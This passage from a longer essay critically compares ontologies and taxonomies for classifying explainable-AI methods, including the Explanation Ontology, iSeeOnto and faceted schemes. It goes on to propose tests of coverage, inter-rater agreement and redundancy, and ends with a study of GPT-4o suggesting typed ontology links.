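The formal definition of trace-based explanations covers only traces from decision trees and knowledge-based systems. If a language model works as an agent and the software around it logs every step, the log fits the prose definition of a trace but not the formal one.

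A better test would have several developers independently enter data for the same explanations, then compare the types that the reasoner infers. Neither article reports such a test. For version 2.0, Chari and colleagues discussed their evaluation with two system designers from their own lab, who suggested clearer wording and wanted more questions about particular applications. This feedback on the questions is useful, but it doesn't show that independent users would classify explanations alike.

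Tiddi, whose pattern the ontology builds on, reviewed Chari and colleagues' submission to the journal in 2022 and asked whether the intended users had evaluated the ontology and how the authors decide where the list of explanation types ends. Another reviewer suggested a user study but accepted that it was beyond the article's scope. After revisions, one reviewer recommended publication but still doubted its impact on real software, because they considered ontology editors such as Protégé inadequate for systems in everyday use.

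### Methods in version 2.0

Version 2.0 is much larger than a typical taxonomy of XAI methods. Chari and colleagues count 135 classes of their own, and 1,707 including those from other ontologies. The new classes include explanation methods, and for eight of these, Das and colleagues take the definitions almost word for word from Arya and colleagues. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are again grouped together, this time under "saliency method". The definition of methods that learn high-level features places them in the "data followed by features category", a phrase that describes a path through IBM's tree.

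A reasoner can't use these definitions, because they are ordinary text. To classify a method, a developer has to read them and choose the one that fits, as with any other taxonomy. Chari and colleagues did this for TED, which they entered as a "providing rationale method" because it fitted that description.

The connections between methods, explanations and people are the real improvement on the tree. In the loan example, Chari and colleagues enter three users with their questions and the methods that help to answer them:

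| User | Method | Type that the reasoner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Two methods that learn rules | Data explanation |
| Loan officer | ProtoDash | Case-based explanation |
| Customer | CEM | Contrastive explanation |

The tree would lead a loan officer and a customer to the same two methods, but the Explanation Ontology also records who is asking and what they ask. A developer can start from a customer's question and follow the links to CEM, or start from CEM and find whose question it helped to answer.

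These links don't help much in choosing between similar methods. The ontology has properties such as "addresses", "supports" and "recommends", but none for stating that one method approximates another or is equivalent to it under a condition. Someone who looks up LIME and SHAP can learn that both are saliency methods, but not that Kernel SHAP is LIME with particular settings.

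## iSeeOnto: an ontology used to recommend explanation methods

Researchers from three universities in Spain, Scotland and Ireland, together with the telecoms company BT, set up the iSee project to let developers choose an explanation method based on what worked for others with similar problems. *Conceptual Modelling of Explanation Experiences Through the iSeeOnto Ontology* (Caro-Martínez, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2022) describes the ontology that the project uses to store and retrieve past solutions.

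The project relies on *case-based reasoning*, which means solving a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. A vet treating a limping dog, for example, might recall a similar dog from last year: what was wrong with it, what treatment it got and whether it recovered. An iSee case has the same three parts: a description of the problem, a solution and an outcome.

### What a case records

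iSeeOnto takes several classes from the Explanation Ontology, including "explanation", "AI task" and "AI method". Around them, it models these things:

| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| AI model | Its task, its method (such as a neural network), the type and size of its dataset, and how well it performs |
| Explainer | The explanation technique and its properties |
| User | The question, the reason for asking (such as trust or debugging), knowledge of AI and of the subject, and equipment |
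| Solution | Which explanations to show, and in what order |
| User evaluation | The questions put to users, what these measure (such as satisfaction), the answers, and a rule for judging success |

A solution can combine several methods. *iSee* (Caro-Martínez, Recio-García and colleagues, 2024) describes one for a neural network that detects defective parking sensors in photographs. If an inspector asks which part of a sensor looked defective, the system shows explanations from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and Anchors, one after another, until the inspector is satisfied. (Anchors searches for a rule that is enough to determine the model's prediction, whatever the other features are.) The project stores such sequences as *behaviour trees*, a kind of flow chart that game developers invented to control characters.

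### The explainer's facets

Wijekoon, Palihawadana and colleagues, in *The Explainer Ontology*, document the part of iSeeOnto that classifies explanation techniques. They took its facets from Sokol and Flach's fact sheets, but kept only some of the 36 attributes. These are the main ones:

| Facet | Values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Portability | Model-agnostic, model-class specific, model-specific | Model-class specific |
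| Concurrentness | Ante-hoc, post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| Scope | Local, cohort, global | Local |
| Target | Prediction, model, data | Prediction |
| Output type | Types of explanation, such as saliency maps or prototypes | Saliency map |
| Presentation | Forms such as text, images or charts | Image |

Two of these are the middle values from the fact sheets: "cohort", which suits TCAV, and "model-class specific", which suits integrated gradients.

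The 2022 paper and the documentation define the portability values differently. In the paper, a model-class specific technique works for "a specific type of AI models" and a model-specific one works for a single model. In the documentation, a model-specific technique works with "a specific type of model" and a model-class specific one works with a "family" of models. Integrated gradients is therefore model-class specific under the paper's definitions, but someone who reads the documentation could reasonably choose either value.

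Concurrentness has a similar problem. According to Wijekoon and colleagues, an ante-hoc technique uses the same model for the task and the explanation, and a post-hoc technique uses a different model for each. LIME fits the post-hoc definition because it builds a second model. But integrated gradients calculates its scores from the network that made the prediction, so it is ante-hoc if the definition is read literally. The table uses "post-hoc" in its usual sense.

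### Integrated gradients as a case

The platform's user study involved a model that looks for broken bones in X-rays. A case based on it could look like this, where the type of network and the clinician's knowledge of AI are assumptions:

| Part | Property | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Task | Binary classification (fracture or no fracture) |
| | AI method | Convolutional neural network |
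| | Data | Images |
| | User | Clinician with high medical knowledge and low AI knowledge |
| | Question | Which features of the image did the model consider? |
| | Intent | Accountability |
| | Equipment | Screen |
| | Requirements | Local scope, prediction as target |
| Solution | Technique | Integrated gradients, as a heatmap over the X-ray |
| Outcome | Was the explanation actionable? | 60% of ratings positive |

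Wijekoon, Palihawadana and colleagues, in *The Explanation Experience Ontology*, define the properties that join the three parts. With these and the properties for explainers, the core of the case looks like this:

```
ex:xrayCase rdf:type ee:ExplanationExperience;
  ee:hasDescription ex:xrayDescription;
  ee:hasSolution ex:xrayStrategy;
  ee:hasOutcome ex:xrayRatings.

ex:intGrad rdf:type explnr:Integrated_Gradient_Technique;
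  explnr:hasPortability explnr:modelClassSpecific;
  explnr:hasApplicableMethodType ex:NeuralNetwork;
  explnr:hasConcurrentness explnr:post-hoc;
  explnr:hasExplanationScope explnr:local;
  explnr:targetType explnr:prediction.
```

The task in the first row of the table causes a contradiction. *The AI Model Ontology* (Wijekoon, Palihawadana and colleagues) lists classification both as a kind of inductive task and as disjoint with inductive tasks, so every classification task would have to be both inductive and not inductive. If the ontology file matches this documentation, a reasoner will infer that classification tasks can't exist, and will report an error as soon as someone enters the fracture detector's task. The entry for forecasting has the same fault.

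This may never have affected the platform, which finds cases by calculating how similar they are, which doesn't require a reasoner. But it suggests that nobody had run one on a complete case.

### From a stored case to a new user

Suppose a vet has a model that detects fractures in dogs' X-rays and wants to see which parts of an image mattered. The vet's developer describes the model and the vet, and the platform compares this description with those in its stored cases. It checks values such as "local" for an exact match, measures the overlap between sets of values, and measures how close classes are in the hierarchy. It then combines the results into one score per case.

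The fracture case would probably score highly, since the task, data and question are nearly the same. But suppose the vet's model is a random forest. Integrated gradients won't work on it, so the developer needs a replacement. The platform first filters the methods in its library by four properties: the type of data, the type of AI method, the task and the software framework. The developer can add further requirements, such as a certain type of output. With five of the methods from the parking-sensor example, the filtering would go like this:

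| Condition | Methods it removes |
|---|---|
| Works on images | None |
| Works on random forests | Grad-CAM, integrated gradients |
| Works for classification | None |
| Runs with the vet's software | None, if all have a suitable version |
| Shows which parts of the image mattered | Nearest neighbours, which shows similar images |

LIME and Anchors remain. The platform ranks them by similarity to the method the developer wants to replace, and the developer makes the final choice.

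Properties in iSee's user ontology can narrow the choice further. One links techniques to the questions they address, and another links equipment to the forms of explanation it can present. A program could use the second property to rule out heatmaps for someone who only has a speaker.

Filtering works well if the library's entries are correct. In the 2024 article, Caro-Martínez and colleagues write that Grad-CAM and integrated gradients can only be applied to convolutional networks. This is too narrow for integrated gradients, which also works on other deep networks with usable gradients. If a curator entered this restriction in the library, the platform would filter out integrated gradients for a developer whose image classifier is a transformer, because iSeeOnto treats transformers and convolutional networks as disjoint.

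If one curator enters the portability of integrated gradients as model-class specific and another describes the same need as model-specific, an exact-match comparison gives the two values a similarity of zero.

### Similar in the tree, different in the mathematics

The main weakness of the recommendations comes from how iSeeOnto relates methods to each other. It has "applies to" relations between techniques and models but, like the Explanation Ontology, it has no relations to record that one method approximates another or that two methods are equivalent under certain conditions. The platform therefore has to judge how similar two techniques are from their properties and their places in the hierarchy.

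For comparing classes in cases, it uses a measure by Wu and Palmer. This takes the depth of the closest class that two concepts share, doubles it, and divides by the sum of the concepts' own depths. Counting "explainability technique" as depth 1, the hierarchy gives these values:

| Pair | Closest shared class | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | Gradient-based technique | 6/8 = 0.75 |
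| Integrated gradients and SHAP | Feature relevance | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| LIME and SHAP | Explainability technique | 2/8 = 0.25 |

The first result is reasonable, since DeepLIFT often approximates integrated gradients. The last is bad, because Kernel SHAP is LIME with particular settings, yet the only category they share is "technique". The hierarchy separates them because it puts LIME under simplification and SHAP under feature relevance, as Belle and Papantonis's table does. Wijekoon and colleagues took the division between these two categories from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

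These are not the platform's actual scores. The platform suggests replacements using a different hierarchy-based measure, along with other properties. For example, LIME and Kernel SHAP are both post-hoc and model-agnostic, which would make them count as more similar. Still, a single "special case of" link would be more useful to a developer who wants to replace LIME with something that works almost the same way.

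### Thirteen approaches from ten papers

To validate iSeeOnto in 2022, Caro-Martínez and colleagues used it to describe thirteen explanation approaches from the literature. These include systems that recommend films to groups, explain a self-driving car's decisions and detect infections in hospital patients. They were able to describe all thirteen with the ontology, and they take this as support for its "semantic completeness".

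The evidence for that is weak. The thirteen approaches come from only ten papers, since integrated gradients accounts for three of them (photographs, eye scans and text) and Deep SHAP for two (local and global). Even a random sample of ten would show little, because all ten would fit about 35% of the time if one method in ten had no place in iSeeOnto.

The ten papers weren't a random sample either. Most came from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey, which had also informed the model, so the model was likely to cover them. Some of the others came from the validation of an earlier ontology that iSeeOnto extends. The researchers also searched Google Scholar for new examples, but they combined their search terms with concepts from the same survey. Members of the iSee project co-wrote at least three of the ten papers.

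The sample was also less varied than the list of topics suggests. Most of the explainers were local and explained predictions, nine of the thirteen users asked only "why" questions, and every user needed a screen. So the validation hardly tested values such as "global" and didn't test spoken explanations at all.

A fairer test uses methods that the researchers didn't pick. Of the seven methods that appear often in XAI taxonomies, five have their own class in the documentation: LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual explanations. LRP and TCAV have none. An editor could put TCAV directly under "explainability technique", but every method belongs there, so this wouldn't distinguish it from the others. The class called "influence function" contains plots of how a feature affects the output, so a curator who went by the name would misclassify Koh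 and Liang's influence functions, which trace a prediction to training examples.

The platform's library is better evidence of iSeeOnto's coverage than the validation. Anyone who adds a method to the library has to describe it with iSeeOnto, and by 2024 the library held 67 methods. But its developers can create a class whenever a method doesn't fit, and classes such as "Wachter" and "DisCERN", which each stand for one method, seem to have been added this way. This is a sensible way to maintain an ontology, but it means the library shows that iSeeOnto can be extended to cover methods people have already added, not that its existing classes will fit new ones.

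The validation also aimed to collect the first cases for the platform, and these results are more worrying. Caro-Martínez and colleagues report that half of the thirteen approaches had no user evaluation. They also say that five had one, which would leave eight without, so the true share may be closer to 60%. The outcome is empty for cases without an evaluation, so the platform can show a developer that a method was used for a similar problem, but not whether it helped anyone.

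### Twenty people and a fracture detector

The 2024 article reports a study of the finished platform. Twenty engineers, managers and desk agents, all with technical backgrounds but no medical expertise, used a chatbot to get explanations of the fracture detector. Each chose to act as a clinician or a manager, picked an X-ray and a question, and rated the explanations. The chatbot could show a heatmap from integrated gradients, similar X-rays found by nearest neighbours, or figures on the model's overall performance.

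The article gives the ratings of the first two methods on two questions:

| Question | Integrated gradients, positive | Nearest neighbours, positive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation sufficiently detailed? | 36% | 14% |
| Is it actionable? | 60% | 50% |

Most ratings for detail were negative. Responses to a separate questionnaire about the whole experience were positive on all four dimensions (learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement). Caro-Martínez and colleagues call these results very promising, but acknowledge that they had too few participants to establish statistical significance. They also suggest that the participants may have struggled with the explanations because they weren't medical experts.

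The most interesting finding is that, on both questions, all the ratings of integrated gradients were positive when people saw it second, but more mixed when they saw it first. An order effect would matter for iSeeOnto because its behaviour trees can record the order of explanations, which an ordinary taxonomy of methods can't. But I would not rely much on this finding, because nearly all the percentages for particular positions are 0, 50 or 100, so each may represent only a few ratings. The order also depended on what a participant wanted to know, which may explain the difference instead.

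The participants judged a chatbot and three types of explanation. They didn't classify any methods or use the ontology to choose between them, so the study doesn't test the classification. It doesn't really test the recommendations either, since nobody compared them with what a developer would have chosen without iSee. The article's conclusion that the platform is useful for *designing* explanations goes too far, because the participants only received them.

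The classification wouldn't be hard to test on the same platform. The researchers could remove one facet at a time, such as portability, and check whether developers get worse recommendations. If they don't, the facet isn't helping them choose.

### Nakagawa's record of one experiment

In *Semantic Description of Explainable Machine Learning Workflows*, a master's thesis at the University of Twente, Nakagawa (2021) built an ontology of explanation methods for documenting how a model and its explanations were produced. It helps a data scientist understand what somebody did with an explanation method, whereas iSeeOnto helps a developer choose one.

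Nakagawa started from ML-Schema, a vocabulary for machine learning experiments, and grounded it in the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO). A foundational ontology defines categories general enough to use in any subject. UFO, for example, distinguishes things that persist through time, such as a dog, from events, such as a dog's visit to the vet. This distinction is useful for XAI because "LIME" can mean an algorithm, a piece of software or one run of that software. Two ontologies that share a foundation are also easier to connect.

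The ontology has three modules, which cover machine learning in general, supervised classification and explanations. The explanations module covers only post-hoc methods, so it excludes models that serve as their own explanation, such as small decision trees.

To try out the ontology, Nakagawa trained a support vector machine classifier to predict which COVID-19 patients would die, then used RIPPER to extract rules that explain the whole model and LIME to get the feature weights for individual patients. After entering all of this in the ontology, Nakagawa ran ten competency questions as queries, such as how balanced the training data were, how the explanations were generated and whether they apply to all patients.

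The queries returned the expected information, but as with the Explanation Ontology, the person who wrote the questions had also built the ontology and entered the answers. One model is also a limited test of coverage. The example does show why it helps to keep the explanation and the training data in one record. If LIME gives a patient's sex a large weight, a data scientist can query the same record to find out how many men and women were in the training data, and whether an imbalance might explain the weight.

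## What the cases show about a good classification

XAI classification schemes have different purposes, so a fault in one can be harmless in another. For example, a glossary for lawyers doesn't need to record that Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME, but a database for developers does. The table below compares seven schemes. The last column is a rough estimate, based on what a curator has to enter for each new item.

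| Scheme | Purpose | What it classifies | Structure | Rule for overlap | Evidence of coverage | Relations it records | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's decision tree | Choose a method from a toolkit | Methods | Tree of questions | One answer per question | Eight methods, with gaps marked | "Is a kind of" | Low |
| Speith's combined taxonomy | Find a method | Methods | Facets | Several values allowed, no rule for adding one | Classes from eleven papers | None between methods | Medium |
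| Søgaard's taxonomy | Find methods and gaps | Methods | Two yes-or-no facets | Values exclude each other | About 20 methods that Søgaard placed | None between methods | Low |
| Schwalbe and Finzel's merged tree | Survey the field, compare and choose methods | Methods, tasks and metrics | Large tree | None | Over 50 surveys and 50 example methods | "Is a kind of" | High |
| Graziani and colleagues' glossary | Share terms across professions | Terms | List of definitions | Separate definitions for some fields | 16 papers and 18 experts | None | Medium |
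| Explanation Ontology | Design explanations for users | Explanations | Ontology | Types may overlap | Questions its authors wrote | Links between explanations, users, questions and methods | High |
| iSeeOnto | Reuse earlier solutions | Cases and methods | Ontology | Single values on some facets, sets on others | 13 approaches, then a library of 67 methods | Links between problems, methods, models and results | High |

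The more formal schemes don't have better evidence of coverage. In nearly every row, that evidence comes from material the scheme's creators chose. None of the seven schemes includes links between methods, such as "is a special case of" or "approximates", which a developer needs when replacing one method with another.

### LIME in four forms

In a tree like Belle and Papantonis's, LIME has a single place:

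```
Post-hoc methods
  Model-agnostic methods
    Explanation by simplification
      LIME
```

A faceted scheme gives it a row of values. Ronge, Bauer and Rathgeber, in *Approaching Principles of XAI*, use nine facets, ordered roughly as a developer would decide them:

| Facet | LIME |
|---|---|
| Goal | Extract knowledge, find faults |
| Target group | Deployers, developers, users |
| Stage | Post-hoc |
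| Applicability | Model-agnostic |
| Methodology | Input perturbation |
| Scope | Local |
| Result modality | Feature relevance |
| Result format | Highlighted input |
| Presentation | Visual, numerical |

Speith's taxonomy and the merged tree have no facets for goal and target group, which are useful to record but hard to fill in. Ronge and colleagues had to infer LIME's target groups from the wording of the original paper and its user studies. Two careful classifications also differ on LIME, even though it is one of the best-known methods. Speith classifies it as a "surrogate model", but Ronge and colleagues do not, although their scheme has that value.

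A thesaurus entry links LIME to other terms:

```
LIME
  Synonym: Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations
  Broader: local surrogates, feature importance
  Related: Kernel SHAP
```

In an ontology, an author has to say what "related" means here. Kernel SHAP is a special case of LIME's general objective but not of the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, so "LIME" needs two entries:

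```
ex:generalLIME rdf:type ex:PostHocMethod;
  ex:fits ex:localSurrogate;
  ex:produces ex:featureScores;
  ex:appliesTo ex:allModels.

ex:standardLIME ex:specialCaseOf ex:generalLIME;
  ex:usesKernel ex:exponentialKernel.

ex:kernelSHAP ex:specialCaseOf ex:generalLIME;
  ex:usesKernel ex:shapleyKernel.

ex:allModels ex:includes ex:randomForests.
```

Suppose the author adds two rules: a special case works on every model the general method works on, and a method that works on a group of models works on each type in the group. A reasoner can then derive that Kernel SHAP works on random forests, even though nobody entered that fact.

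The four forms can answer different questions:

| Question | Tree | Facets | Thesaurus | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does LIME work on random forests? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which other methods are local and post-hoc? | Only by searching several branches | Yes | Partly | Yes, if it records scope |
| Where is LIME if I search for "surrogates"? | No | No | Yes | Only with added labels |
| Who is LIME for? | No | Yes | No | Only with an added property |
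| How is Kernel SHAP connected to LIME? | No | No | Only that they are related | Yes |

"Yes" or "no" indicates whether the entry can answer the question. An ontology could answer all five questions, but only after someone has entered the information.

Confalonieri and Guizzardi distinguish three roles for ontologies in explainable AI, only one of which involves classifying the field. An ontology can serve as a *reference model* that gives developers shared concepts for building explainable systems, as the Explanation Ontology does. Developers can also use an ontology of the subject matter, such as loans, for *common-sense reasoning*. One algorithm uses such an ontology to extract decision trees whose questions use more general concepts, which makes the trees easier to understand. The third role is *managing complexity*, where a program uses an ontology to adjust the level of detail. For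 example, it can tell a doctor that a patient has an 89% risk of a heart attack and tell the patient that the risk is high.

The benefits of the last two roles come from ontologies of loans or heart disease, so they are not evidence that the field needs an ontology of explanation methods.

### Purpose, domain and principle of division

The first criterion is a stated purpose. Nickerson and colleagues ask authors to choose one general characteristic based on that purpose and derive every facet from it. For example, a classification of computers by processing power should cover their processors and memory, while one based on how people use them should cover the interface. For XAI, a scheme for loan officers should describe what they will see, and one for developers should also describe how a method calculates its scores.

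A facet serves a classification's purpose if its value would change a decision that a user makes. If nobody can think of such a decision, the facet doesn't belong. Kundisch and colleagues found that only 53% of the papers they examined clearly stated the general characteristic, so readers of the others can't easily apply this test.

Whoever designs a classification also needs to test its domain. They can give several people a list of borderline items and ask which ones the classification should cover. Activation steering is a good item to include, because only some of its uses explain a model.

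Each facet should also have one principle of division, which can be tested by writing the facet as a question and checking that every value is an answer to it. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) divides papers into classic XAI, standard deep learning with a focus on explainability, and more innovative approaches. These classes mix technique with novelty, so a new deep-learning method could fit two of them, and approaches that are innovative now will later stop being so.

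*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) has a clear domain and a clear principle. It sorts methods for explaining language models by whether the model has an encoder (which processes the input text), a decoder (which generates text) or both. This is convenient for someone who already has a model. But LIME can explain text classifiers of all three kinds, so it doesn't fit in a single category. The type of model works better as a facet that allows several values.

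Even a facet based on one principle can have overlapping values. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists feature importances, counterfactuals, rules, examples and concepts as types of explanation. All five describe what an explanation consists of, but a counterfactual can also count as an example.

### Do two people classify the same way?

A good classification needs definitions that decide hard cases. Ronge and colleagues point out that "model-agnostic" could mean that a method works on every model, that it needs no access to the model's internal computations, or that it doesn't alter the model. A method that covers parts of a photograph and records how the model's output changes needs no access to the internals and doesn't alter the model, but it only works on image models. It is therefore model-agnostic under the second and third meanings but not the first.

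The obvious test is to have two people classify the same methods independently. Suppose they classify 20 methods as local or global, agree on 14, and each call 12 local:

| | Second person: local | Second person: global |
|---|---|---|
| **First person: local** | 9 | 3 |
| **First person: global** | 3 | 5 |

They agree on 70%, but some of this agreement could be luck. If each labelled 60% of the methods local at random, they would both choose "local" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both choose "global" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. Chance alone would therefore give 52% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

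κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61, so these definitions need improving.

The choice of methods affects the result. If each person calls 18 of the 20 methods local and they agree on 18, their agreement is 90%, but kappa is only about 0.44, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. This is a risk in XAI, where samples often contain few global methods, so the testers should include more of them.

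Twenty methods are too few to estimate kappa precisely, but the six disagreements are still useful. The author can ask both people for their reasons, rewrite the definition and test it on different methods, since testing it on the same ones might only show that people remember the discussion. High agreement doesn't prove that a classification is right, because two people can follow the same bad definition.

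Some facets need to allow several values for the same method, and a scheme should specify which ones. Nickerson and colleagues allow each item only one value per facet, and handle overlap by defining a combined value. In their taxonomy of mobile applications, for instance, "interactive" means that information flows both to and from the user. This works for two directions, but three types of result would need seven values to cover every combination.

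Kundisch and colleagues allow exceptions to the rule that a facet's values must exclude each other, if the author justifies them for each facet. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) goes further and tags methods on four facets whose values mostly don't exclude each other.

Tags are fine if there is a rule for when to add one. If the rule is to list only what the user receives, LIME's result would usually be feature relevance. If the rule is to list everything the method builds, the result would also include a surrogate model. Either rule would settle the difference between Speith and Ronge and colleagues. Two people can test a rule by applying it independently and comparing the tags they chose.

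### Coverage and redundant facets

To measure coverage, someone other than the scheme's author should draw a random sample of methods from the scheme's stated domain, preferably ones published after the scheme, and then count how many have a suitable value on every facet. A value of "other" counts as a failure.

The sample has to be larger than the ten papers used to validate iSeeOnto. To have at least a 95% chance of detecting a gap, it needs 29 methods if the gap affects one method in ten, and 59 if it affects one in twenty.

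Few authors do anything like this. Kundisch and colleagues found that only 34% of 164 papers on taxonomies evaluated their taxonomy, most often by illustrating it with real objects. They recommend evaluating a taxonomy with new objects wherever possible, and with people who weren't involved in building it.

Redundancy is easier to check. For example, three facets with two values each (ante-hoc or post-hoc, model-agnostic or model-specific, local or global) give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cells. If no ante-hoc method is model-agnostic, two of those cells, one local and one global, stay empty, and only six are usable.

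Applicability still adds information, because post-hoc methods can be either model-agnostic or model-specific. Speith agrees with Ronge and colleagues that applicability is meaningful only for post-hoc methods, so it is best to ask about it only for those. This also gives six cells, four for post-hoc methods and two for ante-hoc ones.

An author can test a facet by hiding its column and asking someone to fill it in from the others. If they always succeed, the facet is redundant and can be deleted. Wan and colleagues say that three of their facets largely determine the fourth, methodology. But LIME and a plain gradient map can both explain one output of a trained model by highlighting parts of an image, and only LIME alters the image to do so. Methodology should probably stay, because it separates two methods that the other facets would group together.

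### Relations and revisions

Typed relations need definitions as much as classes do. For each relation, the author should state what it means, whether it holds in both directions and whether a program can chain several links. A true example and a false one would help.

A good classification lets someone who didn't build it answer practical questions from its links alone. For example, a developer may want to know whether gradient × input can replace LRP on a particular network. The developer can tell only if the link between the two methods records their exact versions and the conditions under which one can replace the other.

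The scheme also needs a procedure for revision. Kundisch and colleagues list the basic changes as adding, deleting, renaming, reordering, splitting or merging classes, and moving them up or down a level. They recommend documenting each round of changes, but only 40% of the papers that built a taxonomy made clear how many rounds there had been.

A maintainer can test the procedure on a realistic change, such as splitting "LIME" into LIME and SP-LIME. The procedure should specify who approves the split and what happens to existing links. A link recording that LIME gives a global view, for instance, should move to SP-LIME, while most others should stay. The procedure should also make it possible to reconstruct the old classification, in case a published study relied on it.

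### How this compares with Nickerson's criteria

Nickerson and colleagues' 2013 criteria come from information systems research. They say that a useful taxonomy is:

- *concise*, with few enough facets and values to understand;
- *robust*, with enough of them to separate the objects;
- *comprehensive*, so that it covers all known objects, or all their important dimensions;
- *extendible*, so that authors can add facets and values;
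- *explanatory*, so that it tells people something useful about an object without describing every detail.

They also list formal conditions for finishing a taxonomy. For example, no facet may repeat another, and every value must apply to at least one object. A combination of values doesn't have to apply to any object, so empty cells are allowed.

Nickerson and colleagues' criteria support the ones about purpose, coverage, redundancy and revision. The criteria don't cover typed relations, because Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as having only facets and values. A more serious gap is that the criteria don't require two people to agree on how to classify a method. An author can believe that the values exclude each other while readers interpret them differently.

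Conciseness and robustness are useful additions. Nickerson and colleagues suggest five to nine facets as a possible guideline, based on a paper about the limits of human memory. Søgaard's two facets fall below this range, Ronge and colleagues' nine just fit, and Sokol and Flach's 36 attributes are far above it. I wouldn't apply the limit to a database, though, because people can filter by three facets without remembering the other thirty.

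Nickerson and colleagues admit that their criteria are necessary but not sufficient, and that sufficient criteria probably depend on the purpose. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), for example, presents its taxonomy as a graph that people can navigate according to their research needs. The natural test would be to give researchers a task and measure how quickly they find a suitable method with and without the graph.

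### Where the criteria conflict

A classification that covers more has to be longer. Wan and colleagues complain that general XAI surveys explain what the field does and why, but often not how to apply its methods to a particular kind of data. Their own survey is more detailed because it covers only visual recognition, so it is little help to a bank whose data are tables of incomes and debts. A database can hide the facets a user doesn't need, but its curators still have to fill them in.

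A more precise classification takes more work to maintain. Adding a method to Ronge and colleagues' scheme means filling in nine facets, but recording links between methods takes much more work. The 67 methods in iSee's library form 2,211 pairs, and a 68th method would add another 67 to check. Curators can reduce the work by recording only links that somebody has proved or tested, as long as users take a missing link to mean that the relationship is unknown.

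Precision can also make reasoning harder. Confalonieri and Guizzardi warn that with the most expressive logics, a reasoner often can't find every consequence or is impractically slow. EL, a simple logic popular for biomedical ontologies, avoids this by allowing little more than "and" and "some". The Explanation Ontology's definition of a contextual explanation contains an "or", so using EL would require splitting the definition into separate rules.

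An author can raise agreement, as measured by kappa, by merging any two values that people confuse, but after enough merging the scheme no longer separates methods that users need to tell apart. An author who reports kappa should therefore also report how many classes remain and how the methods are spread among them.

### Different ideas of what an explanation is

LIME, LRP and integrated gradients can all produce a heatmap for the same image. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, argue that such methods make different assumptions about whether explanations exist and how people can know them. If they are right, a scheme that puts all three under "feature importance" hides a real disagreement. They distinguish four main positions:

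| Position | Assumption about explanations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | They exist, and people can know them fully | Plain gradients, influence functions |
| Contemporary realist | They exist, but people can only study them from a particular standpoint | LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM |
| Interpretive | They exist only in people's minds | LRP |
| Postmodern | They exist only in relation to something else | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, TracIn |

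Mattioli and colleagues say that using DeepLIFT in science leads to contradictions, because scientists assume that a single output has its own explanation, whereas DeepLIFT explains an output only relative to a reference.

A DeepLIFT score depends on a comparison between two inputs, but it can still be an objective fact about the difference between them. Scientists often explain things by comparison. A drug trial measures how patients do relative to a placebo, and that doesn't make the drug's effect any less real.

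The positions also don't match what the methods calculate. Basic LRP is interpretive and DeepLIFT is postmodern, yet they give identical scores under certain conditions. Influence functions estimate the result of retraining a model without one example, but they are positivist, while Mattioli and colleagues classify the retraining itself as realist.

They could reply that they classify the original papers' justifications for the methods, not the scores. That is legitimate, and they acknowledge that later work may justify a method differently, but then the entries should be papers or justifications rather than methods.

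Mattioli and colleagues also say their analysis is less ambiguous and more complete than existing taxonomies. They don't test either claim, and they concede that the boundaries aren't always clear and that a method may combine several positions. They suggest treating their scheme as a thesaurus or ontology because it contains relations such as "justifies" and "rejects". But they describe these relations only in prose, without the definitions a program would need.

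The objection is still partly right, because researchers judge explanations by different standards. Suppose an X-ray model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the image. A heatmap that highlights the label is faithful to the model, but it will score badly if researchers compare it with a radiologist's markings. Anyone comparing two methods needs to know which standard their developers used.

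A scheme can record this by adding one facet for what the method compares the input with, if anything, and another for how researchers tested its explanations. The first facet would have the value "a baseline" for integrated gradients, and the second would include "finding the right object in the image" for Grad-CAM. These facets would show the disagreement without a separate scheme for each philosophy.

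### Can a language model propose the links?

Typed links take a lot of expert time, and language models could reduce that time. In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction*, Hayouni, Samuel and Algergawy (2026) tested this on 33 ontologies about machine learning, microscopy and other scientific work. They didn't include ontologies of XAI methods.

A language model smaller than GPT-4o first narrowed about 800,000 pairs of concepts to the 95,000 most similar. GPT-4o then proposed a relation for each pair, such as "requires" or "is a type of", with a justification and a reference. It was instructed to avoid vague relations like "related to".

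Experts checked 429 of the proposed links and accepted 344, or 80%. The results varied by subject and type of relation:

| Links | Share that experts accepted |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | 75% |
| Within one subject | 85% |
| Between subjects | 75% |
| Hierarchical, such as "is a type of" | 95% |
| Instrumental, such as a tool and the task it serves | 65% |

Two experts checked 274 of the links and agreed on 90.5%, with a kappa of 0.723. This is decent evidence that they applied a consistent standard, although both worked on the project. Hayouni and colleagues couldn't measure how many correct links GPT-4o had missed, because nobody has a full list of them.

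An accuracy of 80% is good enough for suggestions but not for entries that a reasoner will use. If 75% of links are correct and errors are independent, both links behind a two-link conclusion will be correct only about 56% of the time. Models newer than GPT-4o may well do better, but this study doesn't show by how much.

Curators shouldn't accept a link just because the justification sounds good. When Hayouni and colleagues used another program to rate how well each justification supported its link, the average rating was 0.976 for correct links and 0.970 for incorrect ones. Many mistakes came from words with different meanings in different subjects, such as "training". XAI has the same problem with terms like "influence function".

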